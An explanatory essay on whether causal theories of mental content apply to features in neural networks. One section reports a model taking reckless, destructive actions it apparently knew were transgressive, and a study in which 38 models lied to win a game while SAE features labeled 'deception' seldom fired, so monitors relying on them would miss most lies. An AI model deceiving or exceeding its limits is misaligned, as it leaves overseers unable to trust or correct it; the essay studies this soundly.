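# What Determines the Content of Internal Features in Neural Networks, and Whether Causal Theories of Representation Apply

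## What a feature is, and what it means to say it stands for something

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is a piece of a network's internal activity that researchers treat as one meaningful component. Researchers have reported features for curves and floppy ears in image classifiers, and for landmarks, sentiment and refusal in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Finding features is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by finding the mechanisms inside it. The field's results are often claims such as "this feature stands for dogs".

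Philosophers have argued for decades about what could make a sentence of that form true, mostly with brains in mind. A theory of content tries to explain why a physical state is about dogs rather than about cats or nothing at all. Causal theories start from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause the mental state that represents them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in these theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Language models are an awkward case for them because a model that learns from text alone has no contact with dogs except through what people have written.

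### Activation vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could follow. On the way it converts every token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list, each layer drawing on the lists for earlier tokens as well. The list that one layer produces at one token position is an activation vector. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the process as

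$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$$

where $x$ is the input and $f^{(l)}$ is whatever layer $l$ does to the output of the layer before it. Anyone who holds the model's weights can record these vectors, and can overwrite them halfway through a computation. What the vectors lack is a key.

Most researchers now look for features in directions rather than in neurons, the single entries of the activation vector. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual neurons might code for red, or for a vertical edge, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. A direction $v$ is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation vector $a$, and the product $v \cdot a$ measures how far $a$ points that way. Using directions also allows for superposition, the hypothesis that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that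 are almost at right angles.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer carries information about dogs. The researcher collects some thousands of passages, marks each one as being about dogs or not, records an activation vector $a$ for each, and fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the dog passages and near 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, a sum of −2 about 0.12. This small classifier is a linear probe, and $w$ is a direction. It is the "dog direction" because the researcher's marks had "dog" on them before the fitting began.

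A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no marks. It is a separate network that researchers train on a large stock of recorded activation vectors. Its encoder turns a vector $a$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from $z$. One common version fits on a line:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \quad \hat{a} = W_d z + b_d, \quad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

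ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss increases when the rebuilt vector $\hat{a}$ differs from the original and when many entries of $z$ are nonzero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions that make up the SAE's dictionary. After training, the SAE might rebuild a vector as 3.1 times direction 17 plus 0.8 times direction 902, plus the constant $b_d$, with every other entry of $z$ at zero.

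The reconstruction term ties the dictionary to the network's activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse codes that didn't preserve the original activation. The book adds that training for reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data unless researchers make further assumptions. For example, if every passage that mentioned a dog also mentioned a lead, one dictionary entry could represent both without increasing the loss.

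After training, the entries have numbers but no names. To name entry 17, researchers read the passages on which it is most active and describe what those passages have in common, or have another language model do this. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a good score for such a description means that it predicts when the entry is active on new text. That is useful, but the word "dog" still comes from a reader comparing activity with text, and the procedure doesn't check what the entry does for the network.

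### Vehicle and content

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, collects examples of papers that each use the word "feature" in two incompatible ways. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which implies that features are inside the network. The same paper describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which implies that features are parts of the picture or the dog. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but in places used it for directions in activation space.

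Philosophers call the internal item that does the representing the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content". On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The clearest usage reserves "feature" for the vehicle, so a dog feature is a direction in activation space and its content is dogs.

The distinction between vehicles and contents matters because they raise different research questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask whether vehicles line up with single neurons or with directions, and how simple vehicles combine into complex ones. Their question about content is whether a language model represents facts about real things, or only grammar and which words tend to occur together. A researcher could answer every question about vehicles without getting any closer to answering the one about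 content.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern from one open-weight model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Phi-3's output moved measurably towards the neighbourhood of the original input, compared with a control. But when Phi-3 wrote freely, the text diverged from what the pattern had been about in Qwen2. The paper claims only that the vehicle, meaning the pattern itself rather than its content, was transferred, which seems right. Free-running text is a rough guide to what an internal state stands for, so the result doesn't prove that the content changed. It does show that a pattern's effect on a new model's output isn't enough to establish that the pattern still means what it did in the original model.

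### Meaning that can be false, and meaning that needs no interpreter

"Stands for" is as ambiguous as "feature". Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two kinds of meaning. Someone who says "those spots meant measles" cannot add "but he hadn't got measles". Someone who says that three rings on the bus bell mean the bus is full can add "but it isn't in fact full", because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called the first kind natural and the second non-natural. Tree rings mean years of growth in the natural sense, and smoke means fire, so if there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire. Müller, in *Representation in Digital Systems*, draws much the same distinction between information and representation. Information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history and is always true, while a representation can be false, so a liar misrepresents the world without giving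 false information.

The dog feature might also become active on a passage about a fox. If the feature has only natural meaning, this is not an error, because its activity correctly indicates "dog or fox", or some pattern of words that the two share. The network has mistaken a fox for a dog only if the feature meant "dog" all along, which requires the kind of meaning that can be false. Philosophers call such a case misrepresentation.

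Much of machine learning works with a permissive notion of representation, on which any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it. On this notion, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, accepts that the notion suits a good deal of research, but argues that it leaves unexplained how a state can misrepresent and why it has one content rather than another. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup that is on the right. Their visual states depend on the scene as fully as anyone else's, so dependence alone gives no reason to call those states wrong. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a scrap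 of texture, so on the permissive notion it represents all three.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related complaint. They accept "representation" as an engineer's word for an internal encoding, but they object when researchers move from that use to claims that models capture reality, because correlation does not settle which of a state's many causes it represents. The two best-known forms of this difficulty are the disjunction problem (why "dog" and not "dog or fox"?) and the distality problem (why the dog, and not the image or token between the dog and the state?).

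Sentences and signs have derived meaning, which they get from the people who use them. For example, "%" means percent because people have agreed that it does. Thoughts seem to be different, since a person can think about percentages without any public agreement about what the thought means. Causal theories try to explain this underived meaning, which philosophers also call "original" or "intrinsic", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Smoke also indicates fire without anyone's agreement, but it can't be false, whereas thoughts and sentences can. Müller similarly contrasts a squiggle on paper, which is a representation *for someone*, with a neural pattern, which represents if it has the function of representing within a larger system.

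Once a researcher labels entry 17 of an SAE "dog", the entry certainly has derived meaning. If a typing error then changed the label to "cat", the network would run exactly as before, and almost everyone would say that the label was wrong. That judgment assumes that the entry has a content that the label misdescribes. If the entry's only meaning came from its label, the entry would now mean cat, and the new label would be correct.

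### What fixes content, and what is evidence for it

Spots are evidence of measles, but infection with the virus is what makes an illness measles, and a patient can be infected before any spots appear. Similarly, what makes a direction stand for dogs is a separate question from how anybody would find out that it does. Williams and colleagues distinguish these questions. A theory of content is about what grounds the relation, and the candidates they list include a vehicle's links to inputs, to outputs, to training examples and to other vehicles. Methods for ascribing content, such as probing and intervening, are ways of testing an existing hypothesis.

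Evidence of what a feature represents is easily confused with what makes the feature represent it, because the same fact can be either. On a simple causal theory, a feature represents dogs because it lawfully depends on them, so a robust correlation found with a probe is close to what gives the feature its content. On a theory that says content depends mainly on how the rest of the network uses the feature, the same correlation is at most evidence of that content.

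Joshi and colleagues limit what each kind of evidence can support, using the example of refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, they allow the conclusion that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents it there. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even a neat mapping between internal states and a state of affairs outside the model isn't enough for representation, because models with similar internal geometries may be sensitive to different properties of their input.

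All of this is very good advice about inference, but it doesn't answer the other question. Two people could agree on every measurement anyone will ever make of entry 17 and still disagree about whether it means dogs or the word "dog", because they have different views of what meaning is.

The causal requirement is one such view. It holds that a state stands for X only if its occurrence depends on X, causally or by a law, which makes this dependence a necessary condition. Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, the main developers of causal theories, proposed sufficient conditions. Roughly, if Xs cause a state in the right way, then the state means X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the version that makes causal connection necessary as "particularly strong". Neither claim entails the other, but the sufficient condition allows content to arise in other ways, and some cases seem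 to require this. People think about addition, which causes nothing, and astronomers once thought about Vulcan, a planet that turned out not to exist. A defender of the requirement has to account for such cases or show that they are not real counterexamples.

If causal dependence is necessary for representation, a network feature that lacks the right causal link to dogs does not stand for dogs, even if it plays the role in the rest of the computation that a dog feature would. If dependence is merely sufficient, the feature might still stand for dogs on some other ground.

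### Monitoring a model by its features

AI developers have begun to rely on labels of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview, with a section on monitoring internal activations at large scale during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online digest of the card, an automated pipeline used SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress to flag transcripts. Two months later Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it acts. This safety assessment relies on a claim about what the model's internal states stand for.

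*The Secret Agenda* (2025) suggests that a feature's label can mislead us about its content. It tested 38 models on a game in which lying about one's faction helps one to win, and all 38 lied. Some of the models had SAEs with automatically labeled features, including some labeled "deception". Those features were seldom active while the models lied, so a monitor that relied on them would have missed most of the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying. The labels may have been wrong, or they may have been accurate but unhelpful, since a feature that is active on stories about liars could be labeled "deception" without depending at all on whether the model is lying. In a separate insider-trading scenario, pooled, unlabeled activations did show a separation at the level of whole populations, so the problem may have been more with the labels than with the activations.

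## Causal and law-based theories of representation

Most of the theories that the causal requirement comes from assume that thinking uses mental symbols, such as patterns of firing in a group of neurons, and try to explain what gives the simplest symbols their content. By convention, quotation marks indicate the symbol, so "dog" is something in the head, not the animal. According to Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content*, these theories all start from the formula that a symbol expresses a property P if it is a law that Ps cause the symbol to occur.

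Taken alone, the formula makes mistakes impossible, because a fox that causes "dog" at dusk becomes part of what "dog" stands for. Robert Cummins points out in *Covariance II*, a chapter on these theories, that whenever somebody produces an apparent error, the formula gives a reason to redescribe the symbol's content so that the error disappears. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, traces the problem to causation itself. Only something that exists or happens can be a cause, so if a symbol's cause is also what would make the symbol true, the symbol is true whenever it has content.

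The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests causal theories on four kinds of unwanted cause, meaning things that can cause "dog" to occur but aren't what "dog" means. The first is lookalikes, such as foxes and papier-mâché dogs, which are the usual example of the disjunction problem. A dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode might also cause "dog", and so might the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The fourth kind is the image that a dog produces on the retina whenever someone sees it, which is an example of the distality problem. The question about Fido is a useful test because nobody who thinks of a dog on hearing it has made a mistake, so a theory could explain every error and still not explain why "dog" doesn't mean the question.

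### Normal conditions

Dennis Stampe turned to causes in 1977 partly because resemblance could not explain what a representation is of. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because of the part she played in producing it. Many other things also play a part in producing a photograph or a thought, so Stampe needed a way to identify which cause determines what it represents. He proposed looking at the causes that operate under normal conditions.

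One of his examples, which Fodor quotes, is a tree stump. In a normal climate, a tree adds one ring a year, so the number of rings represents the tree's age. A drought may prevent a ring from forming, and wood-boring insects may leave marks that look like extra rings, but then conditions are not normal and the rings misrepresent the age. Similarly, on this account, "dog" in thought means dog if dogs, and only dogs, would cause it under normal conditions.

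Requiring normal conditions rules out drugs, electrodes and foxes seen at dusk as causes that determine a representation's content. It doesn't rule out questions, which people hear under normal conditions, or retinal images, which form even in the best light.

Fodor also found a problem in the cases the proposal seems to get right. Even if "dog" means dog in good light, it doesn't follow that it still means dog in bad light, where the errors happen. Perhaps in bad light it means "dog or fox". Similarly, the marks the insects left might represent the insects' work rather than the tree's age.

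A causal theory that appeals to normal conditions must also specify which conditions are normal. A thermometer's function is to measure air temperature, so a faulty vacuum in the tube makes it give a false reading of that temperature. The coin in Fodor's pocket has no such function. Its diameter depends slightly on both the air temperature and his body temperature, so it tracks either one when the other is held steady. Nothing about the coin makes one temperature the thing it represents and the other a background condition. Fodor concluded that we can safely appeal to normal conditions only when a thing has a function, an idea that teleosemantics develops.

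In 1984 he was willing to go that way, and to accept that a thinker whose mechanisms were working normally could never be wrong, "if that is the price of a workable theory of representation". He later changed his mind. Boghossian reports that he was moved by the example of someone whose idle thoughts about horses lead to thoughts about cows. A horse-thought has then caused "cow", and nothing has malfunctioned. So even a complete biology of normal functioning might not pick out a situation in which only cows cause "cow".

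### Information and the learning period

Fred Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from probability. On Cummins's summary, a state $M$ carries the information that $p$ if

$$P(p \mid M) = 1$$

and the content of $M$ is the most specific information that it carries. For example, a state that guarantees the presence of a dog also guarantees the presence of an animal. Its content is "dog", because the information about an animal comes along with the information about a dog.

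A probability of 1 is a strict standard. If a state occurred 990 times with a dog and ten times with a fox, the probability of a dog given the state would be 0.99, so the state would carry the information that a dog or a fox was there, not that a dog was there. Past frequencies alone do not determine these probabilities, which Fodor reads as correlations that cover what would happen as well as what does. Dretske himself considered a planet with two liquids, H₂O and a lookalike, XYZ, where a person had learned the concept of water from XYZ alone. He held that the person's concept covers both liquids because H₂O would have had the same effect on the person.

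Since information is always true, Dretske needed something more to explain error, and he proposed a learning period. During this period, a teacher makes sure that only dogs set off an internal state, so the state comes to carry the information that a dog is present and acquires that content. If a fox sets off the state after the learning period, the state still represents that a dog is present, which is false.

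Fodor asks what would have happened if a fox had wandered in during a lesson. Presumably it would have set off the state, since foxes do so afterwards. If what would have happened counts, as it did for the two liquids, then the state carried the information "dog or fox" all along. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the learner. But then the teacher's intention to teach "dog" determines the state's content, and an intention already has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Electrodes and questions raise the same problem, because they too would have set off the state during the lessons. Cummins adds that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so there may never have been a learning period in Dretske's sense.

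Dretske made more progress on the distality problem. In 1986 he discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line the bacteria up with the earth's magnetic field, which in the northern hemisphere leads them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The magnet's position could represent either the direction of the field or the direction of safe water, and Dretske saw no reason to prefer the more distant answer for so simple a creature. But a more complex bacterium might also have a temperature sensor, and a steering mechanism that responds to either the magnet or the temperature. The state of that mechanism would covary with the direction of safe water, but not with the magnet alone or the temperature alone. A critic can still say that it represents "magnet or temperature". Dretske answers that if the creature can learn new cues, no fixed list of nearby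 causes covaries with the state throughout its life, but the direction of safe water does. Cummins counts this as progress but notes that it doesn't help with lookalikes.

### What a law adds to a cause

Causal theorists disagree about what has to stand in the causal relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stampe had in mind a relation between individuals, Dretske a relation of information, and Fodor, from 1987 on, a lawful or "nomic" connection between properties. Philosophers call this last relation nomological dependence.

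When a particular dog causes a particular thought, both must exist. A law connects the property of being a dog with the property of causing the symbol "dog", so it also covers dogs that nobody has met. Similarly, the law that copper expands when heated applies to a copper bar that is never heated. A law might even connect properties that nothing has. There are no unicorns, but it could still be a law that unicorns cause "unicorn", meaning that a unicorn would cause it if one existed. This helps with Fodor's 1984 worry that no symbol could be an effect of something merely possible.

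A drawback of relying on laws is that they do not refer to individuals. Judy and Trudy may share every property that a law could apply to, so a law cannot determine that a thought is about Judy rather than Trudy. In 1984 Fodor saw it as an advantage of causal theories that a given set of tracks was made by one tiger and not by another just like it. A theory that relies only on laws loses that advantage. It also cannot explain thoughts about Vulcan, the planet that never existed, since Vulcan would have been an individual.

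Laws also cover causes that have never operated. If no surgeon has ever inserted an electrode to stimulate the neurons, a theory that counts only actual causes can ignore that way of making them fire. It isn't obvious that a law-based theory can ignore it, because it is presumably a law that a current in the right place makes the neurons fire.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, lets a symbol have any number of causes and looks at how they depend on one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, "X" means X if three conditions hold:

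1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything other than an X actually causes "X"s, its doing so depends on the law that Xs cause "X"s, and that law does not depend on it.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It is not a matter of which connection came first.

Cummins explains the idea with mice and shrews. Shrews trigger a person's "mouse" symbol because they look like mice, and things that look like mice trigger it. If mice stopped triggering the symbol, shrews would stop too. But if the person learned to tell the two animals apart, shrews would stop triggering it while mice still did. So the symbol means mouse, and the person makes an error when a shrew triggers it. If it meant "mouse or shrew", the dependence would not run in only one direction.

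In the Gifford Lectures, Hilary Putnam expresses the dependence by saying that if cats did not cause "cat", then cat pictures, cat statues and the sound "meow" would not cause it either. Boghossian, quoting Fodor, states it more exactly in terms of possible worlds. There must be a world in which only cows cause "cow", and that world must be nearer to ours than any in which some non-cows cause "cow" and cows do not.

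The condition about time excludes cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, yet salivation doesn't mean food. Fodor replies that this dependence is historical, whereas he requires that breaking the basic connection now would break the others now.

The theory gives the intended answer for lookalikes. It also does so for questions, since the question about Fido brings "dog" to mind only because "dog" is connected with dogs. This is an advantage over appeals to normal conditions or learning periods, because this theory does not depend on a situation in which people stop answering questions or following trains of thought.

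Electrodes are a serious problem for the dependence condition. An electrode acts on neurons directly and would make them fire even if dogs had no effect on them, so its power to do so doesn't depend on the power of dogs. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argue that the condition would almost never hold, since nearly any brain event could have an artificial cause of this kind. The same objection applies when a researcher steers a language model by adding a direction to its activations. A defender can reply that the word "actually" limits the condition to causes that occur, and most people never have an electrode in their brains. That saves the theory in most cases, but it oddly implies that a patient's "dog" would stop satisfying the condition when a surgeon first stimulated it, even though the patient's dealings with dogs hadn't changed.

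### Objections to asymmetric dependence

Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once called both of them jade because no one could tell them apart. At that time, anything that stopped either mineral from causing "jade" would have stopped the other too. Because the dependence was symmetric, the symbol could not have meant either jadeite or nephrite. The encyclopedia also argues that it could not have meant jade, since breaking either mineral's connection to the symbol would break jade's as well. This last step looks weaker, because the dependence condition applies only to causes that are not Xs, and jadeite is jade. Fodor can therefore say that the symbol meant jade of both kinds, which is a reasonable account of people who could not tell the difference.

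It is less reasonable when people know there is a difference. Cummins imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are rare, so the children practise on shrews. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one. Cummins says her symbol still means mouse, because she knows that only mice work in the potion. But her connection with mice depends on her practice with shrews as much as the reverse. Fodor answers by setting the history aside and looking at her present dispositions. He could also deny that Broomhilda's symbol is primitive, since she thinks of a mouse as "the animal that works in the potion". Cummins doubts that this reply succeeds, because he thinks one could invent a similar story for almost any symbol.

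Cummins also objects to how the conditionals are judged. To make it true that shrews would lose their power to set off "mouse" if mice did, one has to imagine that the mousey look no longer sets off "mouse". To make it false that mice would lose this power if shrews did, one imagines that shrews no longer look mousey. But one could instead imagine that mice catch a disfiguring disease and stop looking mousey while shrews go on setting off "mouse", which would make the first conditional false. The answer must be that this world is further from ours than one in which people learn to tell shrews from mice. That may be true, but Fodor's theory then depends on a ranking of possible worlds that is hard to check. Cummins admits that he has no decisive refutation, only the sense that so contrived an equivalence no longer explains anything.

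The distality problem is more damaging. Suppose dogs caused "dog" only through a single kind of retinal image. If dogs changed their appearance, they would stop causing "dog", but the image would still cause it. If the image stopped causing "dog", dogs would stop causing it too. The connection with dogs therefore depends asymmetrically on the connection with the image, so by Fodor's conditions "dog" means the image.

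Real dogs cause "dog" through many sights, sounds and smells, so the problem takes a different form. No single sight or sound has the fundamental connection to "dog", because dogs would still cause "dog" through the others. Dogs do not have it either, because each sight or sound, even if dogs stopped producing it, would still cause "dog". There may therefore be no fundamental connection, in which case "dog" would have no content.

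Fodor's best reply, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, is that the list of sights and sounds has no end. Someone with enough background knowledge can recognise a cow from almost any trace, so almost any stimulation could lead from cows to "cow" on some occasion. He holds that a primitive symbol could not mean a list that nobody could complete. Boghossian has doubts about the reply but accepts it for the sake of argument. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) rejects both of Fodor's reasons for thinking that his theory avoids the problem. Even if the reply works for people, it depends on their ability to use any clue. For a creature with a few fixed triggers, the list would be short and the problem would return.

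Several critics have accused the theory of circularity. If foxes can cause a certain pattern of firing only because dogs can, the obvious explanation is that the pattern means dog and that people mistake foxes for dogs. But that explains the dependence by the meaning, when the theory was supposed to explain the meaning by the dependence. Fodor replies that how the connection comes about makes no difference. He writes, in a 1987 book that Cummins quotes, that what counts is "the existence of a reliable mind/world correlation", and one can state that such a correlation exists without mentioning meaning. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition uses no forbidden words, but we learn nothing from it about what caloric is. The comparison seems fair if the aim is to explain content, but Fodor's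 reply is good enough if the aim is only to state a condition that guarantees content.

Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory is closer to its rivals than Fodor admits. If cows are the basic cause of "cow", there must be some possible world in which only cows can cause it. Fodor had criticised earlier theorists for assuming that such situations exist.

Mark Greenberg's criticism is more serious because it doesn't rely on unusual cases. In *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, he argues that dogs generally cause "dog" through some machinery that the other causes don't use, so without that machinery only the other causes would still work. For example, a brain injury might leave someone unable to recognise dogs by sight, sound or touch, but the question about Fido could still make that person think of a dog. If so, the question's ability to cause "dog" doesn't depend on the ability of dogs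 to cause it, and the dependence condition fails even for an ordinary symbol in an ordinary person.

Fodor's theory could be defended on the grounds that it offers only a sufficient condition, so a case in which the condition fails is not a counterexample. Greenberg anticipates this defence and argues that we have to ask whether the laws governing actual thinkers have the right dependence, not just consider imaginary cases in which the conditions hold. If the actual laws don't have it, the theory could be true without explaining any thought that anyone has had.

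### The most efficient cause

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, returns to actual causes and counts them. For each natural kind $K$ and each mental symbol $t$ he defines a success rate:

$$\text{success rate of } K \text{ for } t = \frac{\text{occasions on which a } K \text{ caused } t}{\text{occasions on which a } K \text{ caused any symbol}}$$

The symbol refers to the kind with the highest rate. Rupert supposes that horses cause only 5% of his "horse" thoughts, most of which come from conversation or from other thoughts. Horses still have a high rate, because when a horse causes him to think of anything, it almost always makes him think "horse". Cows seen at night sometimes cause "horse" too, but cows usually cause "cow", so their rate for "horse" is low.

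The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one kind causes a symbol on four of the six occasions when the thinker meets it, a second on three of three, and a third on one of four. The symbol refers to the second kind, which has the highest rate, although the first has caused it more often. Pooling the first two kinds gives seven of nine, or about 0.78, which is lower than the second kind's rate, so the simplest disjunctions are ruled out. A more contrived one, such as "horse, or cow that looks like a horse", might not be ruled out this way, and Rupert excludes it by considering only natural kinds. He defends this restriction by arguing that the sciences give us a list of kinds and that nobody would put this one on it.

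Because Rupert counts what has happened to a particular thinker, electrodes don't matter for people who have never had one. LSD is a chemical kind, but it presumably sets off so many different symbols that its rate for any one of them is low. The thinker's own heart contributes to every thought, so its rate for any one symbol is also low. But a small child may meet the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" more often than pigs, and may respond to the question more reliably, in which case the child's "pig" would refer to the question. The distality problem also arises, because whenever a dog causes "dog", an image of a dog does too, so the image's rate could equal or exceed the dog's. Rupert therefore relies heavily on the assumption that such images are not a natural kind, since nothing else prevents "dog" from meaning the image.

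Rupert's theory has an answer to a problem for other causal accounts, which is to explain why "tiger" doesn't mean mammal when every tiger is also a mammal. Rupert replies that mammals cause many other symbols, so their rate of causing "tiger" is low.

Rupert also questions Fodor's use of "law". Fodor holds that being a cow on a dark night is lawfully connected to causing "horse". Rupert finds this implausible because such cows so rarely have that effect. If he is right, nomological dependence is rarer than Fodor's examples suggest.

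### Whether a causal link can be necessary

According to the encyclopedia, causal theorists typically concede that mathematical symbols, such as those in thoughts about addition, get their content in another way, perhaps from their relations to other symbols. Rupert says Fodor took a similar view of logical words, holding that a purely functional definition can fix what "and" means. For instance, someone who has such a symbol will infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet".

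Unicorns are harder to set aside in this way, because they would be ordinary physical things if they existed. A theory could appeal to a law about unicorns instead of to actual unicorns. Alternatively, a thought about unicorns could be built from symbols for horses, horns and having something, each with its own causal connection. A thought about Vulcan might likewise be built from symbols that describe it as a planet disturbing Mercury's orbit, although laws alone would not help there. This suggests a weaker requirement, under which only primitive symbols for physical kinds and properties need a causal or lawful connection with what they stand for.

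Cases of reliable misrepresentation raise doubts even about that. In a 2013 paper that the encyclopedia discusses, Mendelovici describes a symbol that means "intrinsically heavy". Nothing has that property, since how heavy a thing is depends on where it is. Still, the same sorts of object on earth always cause the symbol, and it would lead someone to expect a rock that is hard to lift here to be hard to lift on the moon. We can explain this mistake by supposing that the person represents heaviness as a property of the rock itself. If the symbol meant only "hard to lift on earth", the mistake would be puzzling.

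A causal theorist can insist that the symbol means something real and that the person just has a false theory about it. This view is possible, and may be attractive for colours. But the theorist then has to say that nobody could have a primitive symbol for a property that nothing has, and Mendelovici objects that a theory of content is a poor reason for believing that colours exist. The case is also a problem for theories that state sufficient conditions for content, because if some real property satisfies the condition, the theory assigns that property to the symbol and no longer counts the case as misrepresentation.

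In a further argument, Buras claimed in 2009 that some thoughts are not about their causes, because a thought such as "this thought is false" is about itself and nothing causes itself. He presented this as a refutation of Stampe, Dretske and Fodor. The encyclopedia replies that all three explicitly state sufficient conditions, citing Stampe's 1977 paper, Fodor's 1987 book and Dretske's 1988 book. Boghossian quotes Fodor as aiming to give "sufficient conditions for one bit of the world to be about" another.

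Fodor and Dretske at times had a stronger view in mind than the detailed conditions they defended. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor asked for a condition that holds if and only if one thing represents another. Dretske's 1981 theory makes the content of a cognitive state part of the information it carries, which sounds like a claim about all such content. Brook (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describes the view in Fodor's later work as being that "content consists in a brain/world relationship", which implies that there is no content without such a relationship.

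Anyone who uses these theories to deny that a state has some content therefore has to argue separately that states of that kind can get their content only in the way the theories describe. That argument can't cover all content, because number words and logical words get theirs in other ways.

Rupert's principle is an exception, because he states it with "if and only if". If the principle covers a symbol and dogs are not that symbol's most efficient cause, the symbol does not refer to dogs. But he limits the principle to unstructured symbols in a language of thought that stand for natural kinds and whose reference the thinker's intentions have not helped to fix. He suggests that an infant's symbol for "object" probably qualifies, and he doubts that most adults' symbols for horses do.

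Using the theories to establish content is logically easier, since it requires only a sufficient condition, but the condition must really be sufficient. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* disputes that Fodor's conditions are. In a comment on the blog discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan makes a broader point that goes back to W. V. Quine. She notes that a mental state has the same natural relations to undetached parts of cows and to brief temporal stages of cows as it has to cows. A condition that all of these satisfy would not show that the state means cow. Fodor, as Rupert describes his answer, first fixed the meanings of the logical symbols and then used them to rule out the unwanted candidates. This makes the content of "cow" depend on symbols whose own meaning does not come from a causal connection with anything.

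## What each theory says about one example feature

We can test the theories on an invented example. An image classifier processes 1,000 pictures, and one of its features fires when its activation passes a fixed threshold. The feature fires on 90 of 100 dogs, 12 of 20 foxes in dim light, 4 of 80 other foxes, and 8 of 800 other pictures, or 114 pictures in all. Those 114 pictures also share some pattern of pixels that none of the other 886 contains.

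Most people would call this a dog feature. The table compares dogs with four other things the feature might stand for, treating proportions among the pictures as probabilities. The last column is explained below.

| Candidate | Pictures | Firings | Chance of candidate, given firing | Chance of firing, given candidate | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
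| Fox | 100 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Dog or fox | 200 | 106 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Dog or dim fox | 120 | 102 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Pixel pattern | 114 | 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

### From firing to dogs, and from dogs to firing

Under Dretske's theory, the feature can represent "dog" only if the probability of a dog given a firing is 1. That probability is 90/114, or about 0.79, so the feature fails the test for "dog". It passes the test for the pixel pattern.

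Lowering the threshold to 0.75 doesn't help, because it would let in not only "dog" but also "dog or dim fox" at 0.89 and "dog or fox" at 0.93. Adding an alternative can never make a description less probable, so a measure of this kind always leads to the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, add that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary, since nobody could say why it should be 0.95 rather than 0.949.

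Stampe's appeal to normal conditions might remove the dim pictures. If all the dogs were in good light, the probability that a picture shows a dog when the feature fires would rise to 90/102, about 0.88, but the feature would still fire on four foxes in good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs even under normal conditions may have no representation of dogs, only one of the wider family that includes both. That would explain the four foxes but not the eight other pictures. If we narrowed the conditions until only dogs were left, the feature might just as well mean "dog in good light, facing the camera".

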